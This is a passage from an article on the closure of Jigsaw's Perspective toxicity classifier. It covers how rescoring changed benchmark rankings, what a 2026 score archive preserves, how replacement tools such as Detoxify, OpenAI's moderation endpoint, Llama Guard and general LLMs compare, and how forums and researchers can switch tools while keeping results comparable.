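| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The first three changes are plainly corrections. Jigsaw had improved the model, and the improvement made old and new scores incomparable.

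The scores of an ordinary set of comments would probably have changed less. RealToxicityPrompts took equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, so a quarter of its sentences had scored 0.75 or more. After rescoring, only 5% of the sentences were still in that range. Choosing so many high-scoring sentences, which are rare in everyday text, also meant choosing many of the old model's false alarms, and almost any new model would have lowered those scores.

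Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from the 37 language models in HELM, a suite of tests that ranks models partly by how often they write something toxic. HELM was only about six months old at the time, but it had added models at different dates and kept each one's original scores. Rescoring changed the results of 13 models and moved 24 up or down the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic passages fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model dropped three places although its result stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the rescoring mattered most to anyone choosing among models with similar results.

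Copying scores from earlier papers can also make a new method look better than it is. The paper that introduced UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, compared it with older techniques whose scores were copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the outputs together, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had in the published comparison.

### What ends with Perspective

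Once Perspective closes, outsiders can't repeat that kind of check or add new models to old rankings. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used Perspective to measure the toxicity of text from six open models. A researcher who wants to add a seventh next year will have to rescore all the text with another tool.

Researchers will also no longer be able to experiment on Perspective itself, for example by pasting in parent comments from unrelated threads to see whether the tool uses the conversation at all.

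Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets and archived the scores it returned for 5.9 million of them. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive gives each text's scores for all six production attributes, the time of the request and an identifier for finding the text in its original dataset. It leaves out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences and access restrictions, so some scores will become useless as posts disappear from the platforms that hold them.

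About a third of the archive comes from Civil Comments, which also has human labels. A researcher can run a new tool on those comments and compare its scores with Perspective's scores and the human labels. Civil Comments also records who replied to whom, so it should be possible to compare the tools' errors at each reply depth. But the comparison will make any tool trained on Civil Comments look better than it is, so it can't replace a test on the researcher's own data.

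The archive can't help reproduce a 2019 study, because it contains only the scores Perspective gave in mid-2026. It also omits the experimental attributes, such as curiosity and "likely to reject".

### What could replace it

The main replacements differ in who decides what counts as toxic and in whether a user can keep the same model for years. Anyone can download and run the open-weight models in the table.

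| Tool | Definition | Reading a thread | Languages | Keeping one version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's, learned from its labelled comments | Only by pasting the texts together | 7 | Save a copy | Free, but needs a computer to run it |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's 13 categories | Only by pasting the texts together | Nearly 40 | OpenAI may change the model behind the name | Free |
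| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma (open-weight) | A policy supplied with each request | Yes, if the request includes it | Depends on the model | Save the model and the policy | No charge per request, but needs more powerful hardware |
| General LLMs | Whatever the prompt says | Yes, if the prompt includes it | Many, with uneven accuracy | Possible with open-weight models, otherwise up to the provider | Usually a charge per request |

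Detoxify is closest to Perspective and has some of the same faults. According to its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The forum software company Discourse lists Detoxify's languages as English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, so a German or Hindi forum would need a different tool.

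OpenAI's endpoint is a free service from a single company, as Perspective was. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among players of romance games, describes the endpoint's model as a smaller one trained to imitate GPT-4o. OpenAI defines the categories, so a forum can't configure the endpoint to allow friendly swearing. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users typically request the model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", which will refer to a different model whenever OpenAI updates the service.

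Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models built to check text against a written policy. Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations between people and chatbots, so good results there don't guarantee good results on comment threads. Whoever writes the policy decides what the model looks for, so two studies that both used Llama Guard may have measured different things.

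The tests by Suvarna and colleagues, described earlier, allow a rough comparison of how often these tools agree with raters from the group a post is about.

| Tool | Correct, all posts | Correct, posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 69.7% | 65.2% |

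A tool would get about 60% by labeling every post harmless, and none of these results is far above that. The differences between the last three tools could easily be due to chance. Newer language models would probably do better, but every tool did worse on the posts with context, so a tool that accepts a thread doesn't necessarily interpret it correctly.

The gap was wider on the Reddit replies that Yu and colleagues collected to study counterspeech. F1 there was 0.15 for OpenAI's endpoint, 0.21 for Perspective and 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model. A general model therefore looks like the better starting point for threads full of hate and replies to it, even though such models tend to overreact to "you".

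Published criticism is a poor guide to which tool is worst. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. A closed competitor may have fewer documented faults only because fewer people have looked for them.

### How Discourse changed tools

Discourse has replaced its scoring tool twice since it launched its Perspective plugin. In April 2023, it introduced AI features that used Detoxify to score toxicity (Discourse, 2023). Detoxify worked well for companies that wanted no swearing on their forums, but flagged too much on more relaxed ones. The thresholds also confused people. One user asked whether a higher threshold would make the filter stricter, when it does the opposite.

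Discourse later removed the Detoxify feature, saying it performed poorly and tied every forum to one model that nobody could customise. Forums now write instructions for an LLM, which reads each new post and replies with a word that triggers an action, such as flagging the post.

The definition of toxicity can change a lot in such a move. The sample instructions in Discourse's *Setting up toxicity detection in your community* list ten reasons to call a post toxic, including advertising, straying off topic, spreading false information and using a sarcastic tone, so even a polite advertisement would count. If the number of flagged posts doubled after the move, the forum couldn't conclude that its members had become ruder.

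The model returns only "toxic" or "positive", not a score, so a moderator who wants fewer flags has to rewrite the instructions. That is harder to do in small steps than raising a threshold from 0.85 to 0.9. The guide also warns that LLM calls can be expensive and suggests checking only a small subset of posts.

Discourse ran into this difficulty in a 2025 trial on its own support forum. The model flagged nothing under its first instructions, and the employee running the trial couldn't tell whether the forum was peaceful or the system was broken. New instructions told the model to judge every post "with a skeptical eye" and to flag it when in doubt, which produced far more alerts. During the same trial, the employee replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Google's cheaper Gemini Flash 2.0. The software didn't yet have a way to test new instructions on a batch of old posts, so the employee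 had to wait for new problems to appear after each change. The employee estimated that refining a prompt this way could take months. A few hundred labelled posts and a way to run them in a batch might have reduced that to an afternoon.

In October 2026 the page for the old plugin still directed its users elsewhere. Discourse staff recommended Workflows, a tool for building automated steps, along with cheap "Decision models" that they said every hosting plan included. But Discourse's page on Workflows lists it only for the Business and Enterprise plans, so customers on cheaper plans would need to check whether they can use it.

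Customers can also use Discourse's hosted LLM, which costs nothing extra within a daily allowance and keeps posts on Discourse's servers. According to Discourse's *What is CDCK/MoM?*, this is a pool of open-weight models. The company chooses one for each task and may upgrade the pool "behind the scenes". This is convenient for moderators, but it recreates the problem Pozzobon and colleagues found in Perspective. Results from an open-weight model are repeatable only if the user knows which model produced them and can run it again.

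### Moving to a new tool

Someone changing tools should first have people label a random sample of the site's own comments, then score that sample with both the old and new tools. For Perspective, this has to happen before the end of the year.

Suppose a forum labels 1,000 opening comments and 1,000 replies and finds 50 toxic comments in each group. The table shows invented results for its old tool at the usual threshold of 0.85 and for a new tool at two thresholds.

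| | Old tool, 0.85 | New tool, 0.85 | New tool, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught, out of 100 | 60 | 35 | 61 |
| Harmless opening comments flagged, out of 950 | 28 | 3 | 13 |
| Harmless replies flagged, out of 950 | 29 | 8 | 43 |

If the forum kept its threshold of 0.85 with the new tool, it would catch far less abuse than before. At 0.60, the new tool catches about as many toxic comments as the old one and makes about as many mistakes, so a moderator would notice little difference in her workload.

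A researcher would still have a problem, because most of the new tool's mistakes are in replies. It wrongly flags 4.5% of harmless replies but only 1.4% of harmless opening comments, while the old tool's rates were almost equal. After the switch, replies would seem much more toxic than opening comments. The forum should make the same comparison for languages, dialects and comments that mention particular groups, with enough labeled comments in each category. Fifty toxic comments per category are too few to compare how much abuse the tool catches, since the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

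If the new tool returns only a word rather than a score, the forum has to adjust the prompt instead of the threshold. It should then check the final prompt on a second labelled sample, because a prompt revised until it works on one set of comments will usually do worse on others.

For a study that covers several years, it is safest to rescore all the comments with the new tool. If the old texts are gone, the researcher can score one recent period with both tools to measure how much their results differ. A simple conversion, such as dividing the new figures by 1.5, works only if the relationship between the tools was the same in earlier years, and nobody can check that without the texts.

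The researcher should then record everything that could change a score: the exact model, the full prompt and settings, the threshold, the date, any limit on length, and which earlier comments the tool could read. Small choices matter even when two studies use the same tool. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective's score for a whole passage, but HELM used the score for the first section Perspective picked out. HELM also had each model continue a sentence five times instead of 25. These differences made HELM's results not comparable with those of studies that followed the original method, even if both requested scores on the same day.

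Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a benchmark adds a model. A forum could do the same every month. If the scores for identical texts change, the tool has changed and the forum needs to recheck its threshold. LLMs can give different answers to the same request, so scoring the set twice on the first day helps show how much variation is normal.

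### A tool that researchers own

Careful records can't prevent a company from closing its service, so Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and run their own measuring tools. They set out ten requirements, five technical and five about governance.

Each release of the tool would have a version number that researchers could cite, and its documentation would define what the tool measures and where that definition stops applying. The tool would accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and would report when that information was missing. Its score would reflect how much raters agree, and its makers would publish separate results for each language.

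The governance requirements would keep the tool independent of any company and open its model, training data and labelling instructions to inspection. People affected by abuse would help define toxicity, outside auditors would publish the faults they found, and several institutions would share the cost. Hartmann and colleagues want separate tools for constructs such as hate speech and incivility, instead of one general toxicity score.

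They say that no existing classifier has both a fixed version and a clearly stated construct. That describes how people usually work, but a researcher can achieve both by saving a copy of Llama Guard and publishing the exact policy she gives it. She still has to show that the model applies the policy correctly.

Other projects suggest that shared ownership can work. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and transferred it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down. MLCommons also maintains a safety benchmark with numbered versions. Neither project measures toxicity in comments, and one that did would need to relabel its comments constantly as slang changes.

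Such a tool is hard to fund, partly because research grants are usually shorter than the tool's life. Nobody has found a lasting source of money for one. Hartmann and colleagues call on three scholarly associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, but they don't estimate what the tool would cost.

The other unsolved problem is privacy. To recognise the cruelty of "They really will hire anybody these days", a tool would need to know that the woman's brother has Down's syndrome and has just found a job. She mentioned both in her comment, but a database that stored such details for millions of people would be dangerous if it leaked. Publishing raters' backgrounds would help explain biased labels, but it could expose the raters too. Hartmann and colleagues avoided the problem in their archive by leaving out the texts, but a tool that reads conversations can't leave them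 out.

Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool now that AI is more capable, which suggests that such a project may be unnecessary. The notice gives no figures, but Discourse's experience partly supports this explanation. A forum moderator can now describe her own rules to a general model, and may not mind if the model changes as long as it keeps catching abuse. But researchers need the same measure from year to year, and general models change too often to provide it unless someone preserves a copy. Hartmann and colleagues add that new laws in the European Union and Britain rely on someone being able to measure harmful content, while platforms have been cutting their moderation staff.

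They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and labelling instructions, which they expect would cost very little. A public release could expose private comments, because Jigsaw trained the 2022 model partly on such comments and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. But even a release limited to approved researchers would let those researchers check old results and run new experiments on the model.
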